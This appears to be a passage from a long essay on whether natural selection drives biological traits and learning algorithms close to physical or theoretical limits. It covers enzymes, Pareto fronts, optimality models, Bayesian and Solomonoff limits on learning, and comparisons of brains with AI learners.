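A better structure is much harder to evolve if some of the changes help only in combination. Lunzer and colleagues tested 168 mutations in *E. coli*'s IMDH, all taken from the working IMDH of another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Even so, 63 of them damaged *E. coli*'s enzyme. One reduced its performance 24-fold, but a second mutation, which made no detectable difference by itself, restored it completely. Selection would normally remove the damaging mutation if it came first, so a lineage could acquire the pair safely only if the harmless one had already spread.

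Selection can fail to reach a possible improvement even when researchers choose which variants survive. *Reverse evolution leads to genotypic incompatibility despite functional and active site convergence* describes an attempt to restore an enzyme that had lost most of its original activity during earlier laboratory evolution. The researchers discarded any variant that reversed an earlier mutation. Activity rose 70-fold in five rounds and then stopped rising, well below its original level. A better enzyme was possible, since the ancestor was one, but the researchers found no single new mutation that improved activity further. Variants that were not the best in their round may still offer other routes to higher activity.

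The same difficulty may have kept animals from evolving wheels.

### Trade-offs and the Pareto front

Many traits serve several tasks, and the best design for one task is usually not the best for another. In 2012 Oren Shoval, Uri Alon and colleagues analysed this trade-off with the Pareto front, an idea from economics and engineering. A design is on the front if no available change would improve it at one task without making it worse at another. Selection should remove designs off the front, because for each of them some other design does at least one task better and none worse.

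On a plot of animals' measurements, such as beak length and depth, one point is the best design for cracking seeds and another is the best for catching insects. If performance at each task falls with distance from its best point, the Pareto front is the straight line between the two points, because any design off the line is further from both than the nearest design on it. With three tasks, the front is a triangle with a specialist at each corner. Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues showed in *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (2013) that the edges usually curve slightly under looser assumptions.

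Shoval's group found such a triangle in measurements of Darwin's finches. Species near one corner had long beaks for probing, those near another had thick beaks for crushing large, hard seeds, and those near the third had small beaks for eating small, soft seeds. A finch in the middle could be the best possible compromise for its diet without being close to the limit for any of the three tasks.

The statistics behind these triangles are weaker than they first seemed. The group shuffled the measurements at random and counted how often the result fitted a triangle as well as the real data did. Edelaar objected in *Comment on "Evolutionary trade-offs, Pareto optimality, and the geometry of phenotype space"* (2013) that this treats the data points as independent when most are probably not. Related species, for example, resemble each other whatever their tasks, so the test can make a chance pattern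 look significant. The original group replied in *Response to comment on "Evolutionary trade-offs, Pareto optimality, and the geometry of phenotype space"* (2013) that its predictions survived new tests designed to avoid the problem. In 2021, other biologists applied a later version of the method to data without any optimisation, and it very often reported a front anyway. A triangle is therefore poor evidence that selection has optimised a trait, even though the logic of the front is sound.

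Trade-offs may also be less common than the theory suggests. Sane, Miranda and Agashe (2018), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations*, tested how 80 mutations affected *E. coli*'s growth on different foods. About 46 per cent affected growth on more than one food, but only 11 per cent improved it on one and reduced it on another. This is compatible with a Pareto front, since trade-offs become unavoidable only when a design is on the front. Competing demands can still slow evolution before then. In an experiment reported in *Application of simultaneous selective pressures slows adaptation*, yeast evolved for 500 generations with either one or three scarce nutrients, and adapted more slowly with three.

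### Matched capacities and safety factors

Natural selection can also stop short of a physical limit when a part works in series with others. In 1981 the physiologists Richard Taylor and Ewald Weibel proposed that animals build each part of a system only as large as the whole system needs, an idea they called symmorphosis. Oxygen, for example, passes through the lungs, the heart and the blood vessels to the mitochondria in muscle. If the heart can't deliver more oxygen, extra mitochondria would use space and energy without letting the animal run faster.

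Dogs can use oxygen more than twice as fast as goats of the same weight, and Weibel and Taylor's group found that the dogs' muscles contain correspondingly more mitochondria. Lung capacity matched oxygen use less closely, especially in goats, which had much more than they used. One suggested reason is that training enlarges the heart and adds mitochondria but hardly changes the lungs, so an animal needs to grow lungs with spare capacity.

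Spare capacity can also protect against rare events. Engineers define a structure's safety factor as its strength divided by the greatest load they expect it to bear. Jared Diamond compiled values of about 5 for the leg bones of a galloping horse, 10 for the human pancreas and 12 for the cable of a fast passenger lift. A bone that could carry five times its usual maximum load isn't necessarily wasteful, because the strength of bones and the loads on them both vary.

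Suppose the heaviest load on a bone in an animal's life and the strength of that bone each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the average.

| Safety factor | Chance that the bone breaks |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 26% |
| 2 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 0.01% |

Raising a bone's safety factor from 1.2 to 2 prevents a break in about one in four animals, while raising it from 3 to 4 does so in fewer than one in a thousand and makes the bone heavier. The best factor depends on how badly a break harms the animal and how much energy it takes to grow and carry the extra bone. *The Warburg effect as an adaptation of cancer cells* applies similar reasoning to cancer cells, which need spare capacity to make ATP when demand rises unpredictably but have to maintain that capacity all the time. A trait can therefore be far stronger or faster than it usually needs to be and still be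 well designed.

### Four cases

ATP synthase fits the conditions well. Enormous populations of bacteria have depended on it for billions of years, and its F1 half wastes almost no energy. Rods also have one main task that has hardly changed, and they respond to single photons even though vertebrate populations are relatively small. *E. coli* has a very large population and has long followed chemical gradients, yet its sensing loses most of the available information. Rubisco supplies carbon to almost all life, including algae with vast populations, but it is slow and often reacts with oxygen instead of carbon dioxide.

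The conditions are therefore wrong about population size for rods, and they make *E. coli*'s sensing and rubisco look like better candidates for perfection than they are. The worked example suggests that rods might not need a large population because no detector can respond to less than one photon, so rods may reach the physical limit before the drift barrier.

We can find similar explanations for the other two. *E. coli* may gain little from better sensing, and rubisco's task changed when oxygen built up in the air. But these explanations come after the measurements. Biologists can estimate a population's size and the age of a task before they know how well a trait performs. They rarely know the shape of its benefit curve or which small changes would have helped, so the conditions are more useful for explaining a result than for predicting one.

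## How far optimality can be inferred from evolution

Biologists rarely know enough about a trait's past to predict how close selection has brought it to a limit, so many instead assume that selection has found the best available design, calculate what that design would be, and compare it with the real organism. A close match looks like evidence that evolution optimises, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the biologists assumed and how many other assumptions they tried first.

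### How an optimality model works

An optimality model consists of a goal, a set of possible designs, constraints and a prediction. *Optimality Explanations*, a paper in the philosophy of science, uses Geoffrey Parker's model of mating in dung flies as an example. When a female mates with two males, the second male fertilises about 80 per cent of her eggs. A male fertilises more eggs by mating for longer, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays his search for another female.

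Parker took the goal to be the most eggs fertilised per minute, and the possible designs to be all the lengths of time, t, that a male could spend mating. The constraints were the share of eggs fertilised after a given time, f(t), and the time T that a male needs to find each female and guard her afterwards, about 156 minutes. The best mating time is the one that maximises

f(t) / (T + t).

The model predicted 41 minutes, and real dung flies mate for 36 on average.

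A gap between a trait and its predicted optimum could mean that selection has not optimised the trait, or that the model is missing something. Great tits in a wood near Oxford laid eight or nine eggs on average between 1960 and 1982, although clutches of 12 produced the most surviving young. In 1987 Mark Boyce and Christopher Perrins explained the difference by adding bad years to the model. Large broods do especially poorly in those years, so birds that lay smaller clutches can leave more descendants in the long run. A year later Richard Pettifor, Perrins and Robin McCleery proposed a different constraint, that each pair has its own limit on how many chicks it can feed.

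Either change can make the failed prediction succeed, so the average clutch size can't show which change is right. Pettifor's group needed separate evidence for its version. They moved chicks between nests and found that pairs generally did best with the number of chicks they had produced themselves.

### The spandrels of San Marco

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued that biologists had made this kind of rescue too easy. They began with the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that support its dome. A dome on rounded arches leaves such spaces, and artists filled them with mosaics. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around them.

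Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often made the visitor's mistake by dividing an organism into separate traits and looking for the purpose of each one. The human chin, for example, may just result from two parts of the jaw growing at different rates. If so, there is no best possible chin to compare it with.

Gould and Lewontin also objected that when one adaptive explanation failed, biologists replaced it with another. David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of mountain bluebirds. The resident males attacked it most fiercely early in the breeding season, and Barash concluded that they were guarding against being cuckolded. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that he had used the same stuffed bird each time, so the males might have learned that it was harmless. When other researchers tried a similar experiment with eastern bluebirds, the males showed no such behaviour. The researchers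 suggested that eastern males had fewer potential mates and could not risk driving one away. They had no independent evidence for this explanation, which preserved the idea that both species behaved optimally.

Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that trying another hypothesis when one fails is normal in science, which is fair if the new hypothesis makes a prediction that could also fail. Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, parodied the title of Gould and Lewontin's paper and criticised its rhetoric. Explanations that don't involve selection need testing too. In 1996 the engineer Robert Mark argued that the spandrels' masonry helps hold up the dome, so even Gould and Lewontin's own example may not be a mere by-product.

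### Testing the constraints or testing optimality

John Maynard Smith conceded in 1978 that the difficulty of testing optimality models was the most damaging of Lewontin's criticisms. In 1990 he and Parker replied that the models assume selection produces the best design, rather than trying to show that it does, and test whether the biologist has understood the goal and the constraints. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) similarly argues that the models are useful whether or not selection optimises most traits.

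This is a good defence of the method, but it weakens the inference that evolution reaches limits. If researchers treat every failed prediction as a sign that they have misunderstood the constraints, their successful predictions can't be evidence for the optimality they assumed.

In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober (1994) proposed a way to test whether a trait is optimal. Adaptationism is the view that most traits are best explained as solutions optimised by natural selection, so supporting it takes more than showing that selection was an important cause of a trait. A model that includes only selection must predict the trait's measured values to within statistical error, and adding other processes, such as chance or genetic constraints, should not make the predictions noticeably better. The model must also fit all individuals equally well, because an average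 can match the prediction even if hardly any animal behaves optimally. If a rival model without selection fits just as well, biologists need more data.

Orzack and Sober found only two sets of studies, among hundreds, that allowed such a test. One set covered digger wasps, which either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. In New Hampshire, the mix of the two behaviours matched the model's prediction, and individual wasps did not differ significantly in their mix. The same model failed for wasps in Michigan. The other set covered the ratio of sons to daughters in 12 strains of a parasitic wasp. Most strains changed the ratio in the predicted direction, but not to the predicted values, and some strains fitted better than others. Selection had clearly influenced the ratio but had not made it optimal.

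Most of the other studies checked only whether a trend went in the right direction, which left a lot to personal judgement. Orzack and Sober described one set of wasp data that some biologists praised for its "incredible precision", while another saw a great deal of scatter. They suggested that 40 or 50 proper tests might settle the matter, and that 45 successes out of 50 would be enough to support adaptationism.

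Even that result would not show that organisms are near physical limits. Orzack and Sober count a trait as optimal if it is the best of the locally available designs, so an elephant's legs can be optimal even though elephants can't escape predators by flying. A compound eye could also be optimal in this sense despite its poor resolution.

### Letting data decide how optimised a system is

Instead of asking whether a system is optimal, Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, ask how strongly it is optimised. Let U be a score for how well a design does its job. Before seeing any data, they assume that the probability of finding a particular design is proportional to

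e^(βU).

If β is zero, every design is equally likely, which represents no optimisation. As β rises, the best designs become more likely. With β at 10, for example, a design that scores 0.9 is about 150 times as likely as one that scores 0.4. The researchers then find the β that best fits the measurements and convert it to a scale on which 0 is the average score of a random design and 1 is the highest possible score.

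They tried this on 250 neurons from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, using the theory that such cells should respond strongly to a few natural images and hardly at all to the rest. They compared the neurons with a million random filters, and 204 of the 250 scored higher than 95 per cent of them. The whole group averaged 0.69, but one cluster of 135 neurons scored 0.94, another of 95 scored 0.52, and the remaining 20 did no better than chance.

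The result depends heavily on the assumed goal. The group tested 117 output cells from rat retinas. The cells scored 0.85 under the theory that a cell signals how much the light differs from what its recent past would predict. They did worse than random designs when the group instead assumed that the goal was to transmit as much information as possible about the light at each moment.

The score also depends on which designs are considered possible. The cells scored 0.85 against filters with a particular simple shape and the same timescale, but 0.74 against the best filter of any shape and timescale. A high score can therefore show that a system is near the limit for a restricted set of designs without showing how far that limit is from the physical one. Random designs are also a low standard, since most of them probably do nothing useful.

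Młynarski and colleagues warn that a more flexible goal makes it easier to call a system optimal. Researchers often adjust constraints by hand until a prediction looks right, which amounts to fitting the model to the data without saying so. Their method makes the adjustment explicit and measures its uncertainty. But if the goal could take any form, the method would always yield one for which the system was optimal.

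In 2025 Thomas Sokolowski, Gašper Tkačik and two colleagues published a model of the gene network that signals each cell's position in a fruit fly embryo. They adjusted more than 50 parameters to give the cells as much information about their position as a limited number of molecules allowed. The best networks closely resembled the real one. This was a stricter test than comparing the real network with random designs, although the model still took the main features of the fly's genetic machinery as given.

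### Why optimal systems can vary

Orzack and Sober treat differences between individuals as a warning that a trait isn't optimal, but Bauer, Bialek and colleagues argue in *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) that a system's parts can vary a lot even when its performance is almost perfect. Near an optimum, the performance lost by changing one parameter is roughly proportional to the square of the change. If performance is 10,000 times less sensitive to one parameter than to another, the first has to change 100 times as much to do the same harm, so selection will have little effect on small differences in it.

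This explains why the human retina can be irregular while the lenses of an insect's eye form an almost perfect grid. In a compound eye, the spacing of the receptors also sets the width of each lens, so an irregular grid would make some lenses too narrow and blur their part of the image. *Structure of deviations from optimality in biological systems* (2009) found a similar pattern in the positions of a worm's neurons and in the metabolism of *E. coli*. In both, the components that mattered least departed furthest from the calculated optimum.

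Differences between individuals are evidence against optimality only if they affect performance. A test of optimality should therefore compare how well individuals perform rather than how closely their parts match a predicted design.

### Designs that history explains

Selection can only improve on what a lineage already has. Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience?*, compares explanations that ignore this to saying that rich people are rich because they want to be. Poor people want to be rich too, so an explanation of wealth has to include where each person started and what happened to them.

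The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box, is a well-known example. On the left side, it runs from the brain down into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart and comes back up the neck. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a short route past the arteries of the gills. As later animals evolved longer necks and their hearts moved further from their heads, the nerve stayed looped around its artery and lengthened. In a giraffe it is roughly 4 metres long, although the voice box is close to the brain. At 50 metres a second, a signal takes about 80 milliseconds to travel along it.

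In fewer than one person in a hundred, the nerve on the right side goes straight to the voice box because the artery it normally loops around has developed in a different place. These people can usually speak normally, so a direct route can work, but the misplaced artery sometimes makes swallowing difficult. So a mutation that shortened the nerve would probably also have to change how the arteries form.

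The inverted retina is a weaker example of bad design. In vertebrates, light has to pass through layers of nerve cells before it reaches the rods and cones, and the optic nerve leaves a blind spot where it passes through the retina. An octopus's receptors face the light, so it has neither problem. But the nerve layers are almost transparent, and at the centre of our gaze they are pushed aside. In 2007 Kristian Franze and colleagues found that Müller cells, which are long cells in the guinea pig retina, guide light through these layers like optical fibres. The inverted arrangement also puts the receptors next to the tissue that supplies and renews them, and it saves space in very small eyes.

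These findings show that the inverted retina does much less harm than biologists once thought, but not that it is the better design, because selection may have shaped the Müller cells to reduce a problem that octopuses never had.

A trait can also suit a task well without having evolved for it. Bees' colour receptors are well suited to telling flowers apart, but Lars Chittka pointed out in 1996 that related animals have similar receptors, inherited from ancestors that lived before flowers existed. Much of the match must therefore have come from flowers evolving colours that bees could already distinguish.

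### Why the famous examples are unrepresentative

Physicists can compare a trait with a limit only if they can calculate the limit, which is easiest for traits with one well-defined task. Mattingly and colleagues note that such comparisons have worked especially well for sensing, where a mathematical theory of the best possible estimate already exists. *Can evolution be predicted*, from ISTA, the Austrian institute where Młynarski's group worked, similarly names systems under hard physical limits, such as eyes, as good candidates for prediction. Selection is also most likely to bring a trait close to a limit when the trait has a single, lasting task, so these traits are a poor guide to traits with many competing tasks.

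Traits near their physical limits are also more likely to become well known. Suppose 100 of 1,000 traits are near their limits, and half of those become well known, but only 5 per cent of the other 900 do. The well-known traits would then include 50 that are near a limit and 45 that are not, so more than half would be near a limit, although only a tenth of all traits are. Nobody has measured how strong this bias is, but such a preference for striking results could make evolution look far better at optimising than it is.

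Researchers also tend to look for a forgotten constraint when a prediction fails, but they have less reason to keep looking when it fits. The claim that bacteria count every molecule lasted for decades before anyone measured the signals inside the cell. In 2025, a year after those measurements appeared, Bauer and colleagues still listed bacterial navigation among their opening examples of near-perfect performance.

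Bad designs can become famous too, as the laryngeal nerve and the blind spot did, because they are memorable evidence that evolution doesn't plan ahead. Collecting more famous cases of either kind won't show how often selection gets close to a limit. To learn that, biologists would have to choose traits before knowing how well they perform. The survey of several thousand enzymes comes closest to doing this, and most of those enzymes were far from the diffusion limit.

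## What an optimal learning algorithm would be measured against

Biologists can compare thousands of enzymes with the diffusion limit because the same physics applies to all of them. Photon counting has an equally clear limit, since no detector can register more photons than reach it. Learning in general has no such limit, because a learner's best possible score depends on which environments it might face.

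A learning algorithm, the rule by which a system changes itself in response to experience, can be ideal in one environment and harmful in another. Suppose a bird eats a red berry and falls ill. If nearly all the red berries in its forest are poisonous, it should stop eating them after that one meal. But if only one bush in a hundred is poisonous, it should keep eating them, because giving them up could cause it to starve.

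### Counting the possibilities

We can calculate a limit if we list the possibilities in advance. If exactly one of 1,024 equally likely rules is true, no yes-or-no observation is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the rules that remain. Halving 1,024 ten times leaves one, so a learner needs at least ten observations to identify the rule reliably.

The minimum number of observations rises when each one is less informative. If each answer is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it carries at most 0.53 bits, and the learner needs about 19 answers. If each observation can test only one rule, the learner needs about 512 observations on average.

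The minimum falls if some rules are more likely than others. Suppose one rule has a 50 per cent chance of being true and the other 1,023 share the rest. A learner that starts with these probabilities can test the most likely rule first, and needs only about six observations on average. It needs fewer because it has a better prior, which is what a learner assumes before it sees any data.

### The best learner for a given prior

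Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine a prior with data. The learner multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis, h, by the probability that h gave to the data, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(h | data) = P(data | h) × P(h) / P(data).

To predict what comes next, it averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its hypothesis's new probability. If we score predictors by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, no predictor does better on average over worlds drawn from the prior.

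*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound on how much such a learner can get wrong. Suppose the world produces a fixed sequence of events, and the learner's prior gave this sequence a weight of w. The total probability the learner assigns to wrong answers, summed over infinitely many steps, can't exceed ln(1/w). This limit is 0.7 for a weight of one half, 6.9 for one in 1,024 and 13.8 for one in a million. If the weight is zero, there is no bound, and the learner may never learn to predict the sequence.

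Bayesian inference therefore sets a constrained limit, with the prior held fixed. A learner can come very close to that limit on average and still do badly in particular worlds. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors that only approximate the Bayesian ideal. Averaged over worlds according to the prior, a small approximation error does little harm. But in a single world with prior weight w, the extra prediction error can be as large as the approximation error divided by w, up to a constant factor. If w is one in 1,000, the extra error can be roughly 1,000 times the approximation error. A brain could therefore be nearly ideal for the situations its ancestors usually met and still be very inefficient at learning algebra.

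### When every world is equally likely

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, published in 1996, show that learning is impossible under a prior that treats all possible worlds as equally likely. Suppose that berries differ in three yes-or-no features, which gives eight kinds, and that a bird has found out whether each of five kinds is poisonous. The other three kinds could be safe or poisonous in eight combinations. If every possible world is equally likely, so are these eight combinations, whatever the bird found out about the first five kinds. Any way of guessing about the other three will therefore be right half the time on average. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves a general version, in which every algorithm has the same average error on cases it has not seen.

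The theorem is correct, but it describes a very strange set of worlds, almost all of which have no pattern to find. We can measure a pattern by how much a computer program could shorten a description of the data. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in 1,000 sequences of any given length can be shortened by more than ten bits.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a lot of structure, and that the built-in preferences of artificial neural networks suit that structure well, so one learner can do well on many different problems. Even so, the no-free-lunch theorems mean that we can't rank learners without deciding which possible worlds to consider. To calculate the limit for a real animal, we would need to know how likely it is to face each kind of problem, and nobody knows those probabilities.

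### Favouring simple worlds

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every world a computer could simulate and favours the simple ones. If the shortest program that generates a world is K bits long, that world's prior weight is roughly 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian inference with this prior.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that its total error is finite in every such world. For a sequence of 0s and 1s, take the difference at each step between the true probability of a 1 and the predicted one, square it, and add up the squares for ever. The expected total is at most

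½ ln 2 × K ≈ 0.35K.

If a 100-bit program generates the world, total squared error is limited to about 35. A predictor could reach that limit by being off by one half about 140 times, after which it could make no more errors.

This comes closer than anything else to a universal benchmark for learning, but nobody can run it. Finding the shortest program that fits the data would mean trying every short program, and some of them run forever without producing the next symbol. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes that any predictor with Solomonoff's guarantee must be incomputable, so a better method of calculation would not help. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can write a program that runs the predictor at every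 step and then outputs whichever symbol it gave the lower probability. That program is a computable world in which the predictor's probabilities are off by at least one half at every step.

The guarantee is also of little use for learning from a few examples. K depends on the programming language, and changing the language can increase K by the length of a translator between them. A translator of 1,000 bits would add up to 350 to the permitted error. That increase hardly matters over a billion predictions, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the theorem as a justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. If an animal has to learn from ten examples, the choice of language could matter more than the data.

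### The energy needed to learn

Physics does set a limit on how energy-efficient learning can be. Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, modelled a neuron that has to learn whether to fire in response to each of a fixed set of inputs. They proved that the information it gains can't exceed the entropy, or disorder, that it produces by adjusting its connections. Learning one bit therefore produces at least as much entropy as releasing heat equal to the Landauer limit. They defined the efficiency of learning as the information gained divided by the entropy produced, so it can't be more than 1. They tested Hebbian learning, a rule that strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends fire together. In a neuron with many connections, the rule's efficiency stayed below 1 even when learning was infinitely slow.

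The limit is far too high to restrict a brain. At body temperature, 20 watts would be enough to learn about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The limit also doesn't restrict how many examples a learner needs. One learner might get a bit from a single example and another might need a thousand, and both could produce the same entropy. Goldt and Seifert chose the right answer for each input at random and showed their neuron the same inputs repeatedly, so it can't generalise. Their limit applies to memorising as much as to finding a pattern.

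### People against an ideal observer

For some narrow tasks, researchers can specify the possibilities and calculate what an ideal learner would do. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge, about 55 millimetres tall, by looking at it and feeling it. Each sense gives an estimate with random errors. The best combination gives vision a weight of

σ²(touch) / (σ²(sight) + σ²(touch)),

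where σ² is the variance of the errors, so the more reliable sense counts for more.

Ernst and Banks first measured each sense by itself. People could detect a height difference of about 8.5 per cent by touch, 4 per cent by sight when the picture was clear, and about 20 per cent by sight when it was very noisy. An ideal observer would therefore give vision a weight of 82 per cent with the clear picture and 15 per cent with the very noisy one. Ernst and Banks then secretly made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 millimetres, and found that people's judgements shifted between the two roughly as predicted. They had calculated the prediction entirely from the single-sense tests, without adjusting it to fit the later results.

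The weights are better evidence than the accuracy because, with a clear picture, the ideal combination can detect a difference as small as 3.6 per cent, hardly better than the 4 per cent detectable by sight alone. The experiment also tested how people use two estimates, not how quickly they had learned which sense to trust.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, tested whether people have the right priors. They asked 350 students questions such as how much a film would earn in total if it had taken $40 million so far. The best answer depends on how film earnings are distributed. Most films earn little and a few earn a huge amount, so the best guess is about 1.5 times the takings so far, or $60 million. The same rule would be absurd for life spans, since it would predict that a 75-year-old lives to 112 and a 10-year-old to 15.

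The researchers calculated the ideal answers from real records. The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the ideal for life spans, film earnings, film lengths, the lengths of poems and the terms of US representatives, and close to it for the baking times of cakes. Two other results depended on priors that the researchers chose after seeing the answers. The students overestimated the reigns of pharaohs, so the researchers asked 35 others how long a typical reign was and based a new prior on their answer, 30 years. With that prior, the ideal answers fitted the students' answers. For time spent on hold on the telephone, nobody knew the true distribution, so the researchers chose the one that best matched the students' answers. These two results may show what people believe, but not that the beliefs are right.

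Medians can also make individuals look better than they are. In 2008 Michael Mozer and colleagues showed that a crowd could produce the same medians even if each person remembered only two examples of each kind of thing. No one counted how many films or poems the students had come across, so the original study also doesn't show how efficiently they had learned.

On other problems, people depart a long way from the ideal. In a well-known puzzle from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 85 per cent of a city's taxis are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness to an accident says that the taxi was blue, and witnesses are right 80 per cent of the time. The chance that it was blue is

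0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) ≈ 41 per cent,

but people typically say 80 per cent, which ignores how rare blue taxis are. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. Griffiths and Tenenbaum regard their results as evidence against the view that people ignore priors. Both findings could be right if people use frequencies they have picked up from experience better than percentages they read in a puzzle.

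### How fast animals learn

Experiments on conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts a reward, measure learning more directly. Kakade and Dayan's *Acquisition and Extinction in Autoshaping* discusses pigeons that get food whenever a light has been on for 4 seconds, with 20 seconds of darkness between lights. The birds take about 60 rewards to start pecking at the light. If the light were unrelated to the food, each reward would have a one in six chance of arriving while it was on, the same as the chance of rolling a 1 with a fair die. Most of us would suspect the die after five or six 1s in a row. By this standard, the pigeon uses about ten times as many examples as it needs.

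Whether the pigeon's learning looks optimal depends on the assumptions we attribute to the bird. Experimenters usually feed the birds in the cage beforehand to get them used to it, so the birds already expect food there when the light first appears. In Kakade and Dayan's model, the light has to compete with the cage as a predictor of food, which slows learning. If experimenters first leave the birds in the cage without food, the birds learn about the light very quickly, as they do in the model. But Kakade and Dayan built the model to account for such results, so its success is weaker evidence of optimal learning than a prediction made in advance would be.

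*The rat approximates an ideal detector of changes in rates of reward* (Gallistel, 2001) describes rats that pressed two levers for rewards. When the reward rates changed often, the rats adjusted about as quickly as an ideal Bayesian detector could, but after many sessions without a change, they adjusted slowly. The slowness might be a failure of learning, or it might reflect a sensible belief that the rates rarely change.

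Even the number of examples is a poor unit for measuring learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water, and varied only the time between trials.

| Gap between trials | Trials needed to learn | Gap × trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
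| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 17 | about 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |

The mice needed about an hour and a half of training, whether that time included 9 examples or 176. Anyone comparing mice with a machine by counting examples could therefore change the result twentyfold by changing the time between examples.

Harris and Gallistel (2026), in *Information, certainty, and learning*, trained 14 groups of rats and found that learning speed depended on the average time between rewards divided by the average time from signal to reward. The larger this ratio, the more information the signal carries about when food will come. Burke's group thinks learning speed depends on the time between rewards rather than this ratio, so the exact rule is still in dispute. In the 12 groups with the most informative signals, 23 per cent of the rats seemed to learn from a single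 trial, although the evidence was statistically significant for fewer than a third of those. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* reports that rats can also learn to press a lever after one reward, even when the reward comes minutes after the press.

These experiments detect learning only once the animal acts on it, so a pigeon that starts pecking after 60 rewards might have learned what the light meant much earlier. In *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning*, Gershman (2025) shows that a classic learning rule, which adjusts expectations after each surprise, can estimate reward rates well enough to explain much of the data if we change the assumption about when the animal responds.

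### Brains against artificial learners

Without a general limit, researchers often compare brains with machines on sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) used a game in which players see one or more numbers that fit a hidden concept and judge which other numbers fit it too. People generalised from a single number, using rules and similarity, while the language model GPT rarely went beyond the number it had seen and needed several examples to generalise well. People's answers were closer than GPT's to those of a Bayesian model. But that model starts with a list of plausible concepts, and a list that seems natural to people will favour people in the comparison.

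In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) concludes from recent research that language models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks. The gap looks enormous for language itself. According to *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026), young children hear at most a few thousand words a day. At 5,000 a day, a child would hear about 9 million words in five years. The largest language models train on more than 10 trillion words and pieces of words, about a million times as many.

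A child receives more data than the model if sensory input is counted in bits. Ten trillion pieces of text, at about 16 bits each, come to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. The cones in one eye could deliver that much in under two days, at more than a billion bits a second. Most of those bits are redundant, and few of them help a child learn grammar, but the million-to-one ratio excludes them all. It also doesn't account for how much more the model has to learn, including dozens of languages and the contents of whole libraries.

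Machines have done well against people given the same amount of practice. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, a program that learned 26 Atari video games from about two hours of play on each. Its median score was slightly above that of human testers who had practised for a similar time.

Ranking two learners, like ranking an eye and a telescope, doesn't show how close either is to the limit. But if a machine beats the brain on a task, and both started with equally useful knowledge, then the brain falls short of the limit on that task by at least the difference between them.

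Learners almost never start with the same prior knowledge. Suppose that two animals have to find the right rule among 1,024, and that one of them inherits brain wiring that rules out all but four. If each observation halves the remaining possibilities, that animal needs two observations and the other needs ten, even if both use the same learning algorithm. Natural selection supplied the other eight bits over many generations. Li and Teng describe a similar arrangement in machines, in which a slow outer process of training shapes a fast inner process that adapts to each new task. If we count only the inner process, a brain or a trained model will look far more efficient than its whole history would justify.

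Removing priors can show how much they help. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that its objects looked unfamiliar but its rules stayed the same. People took about twice as long to finish it, but an artificial learner that started without knowledge of such objects did about as well as before. The experiment can't separate what the players inherited from what they had learned since birth. The human genome could hold at most about 6 billion bits, and nobody knows how many of them shape what a newborn brain expects.

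## Which group of designs neural learning most resembles

Nobody can calculate how well a brain could learn, so people have argued by analogy with designs that physicists and engineers understand better. They treat those designs as a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to a new one to inform a judgement about it. Better algorithms could add very little if learning resembles ATP synthase, which works close to its physical limit, but a great deal if it resembles photosynthesis, which falls far short of its limit.

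### From efficient cells to efficient minds

Cannell argued that the brain's hardware is near a practical limit, and in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) he extended the claim to its algorithms. Neural circuits have been evolving for about half a billion years, and he argues that distant lineages arrived at similar general solutions. AI researchers then reached the same kind of solution with large neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference. Cannell thinks that if a far better method existed, evolution or AI research would probably have found it. He considers a sudden improvement of many orders of magnitude unlikely, though he says he has found room for perhaps a few.

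Evolution and AI research both arrived at neural networks, but the two searches were not independent, because AI researchers took the idea from brains. Evolution was also limited to circuits that cells can build. The agreement is good evidence that neural networks are a sensible way to learn, but weak evidence that nothing else is much better.

Cannell also points to video games. Each new console let programmers write better games, and within a few years they had reached the limits of the hardware. No programmer could run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari. But programmers could rewrite their code from scratch, which a lineage of animals can't do with its brain.

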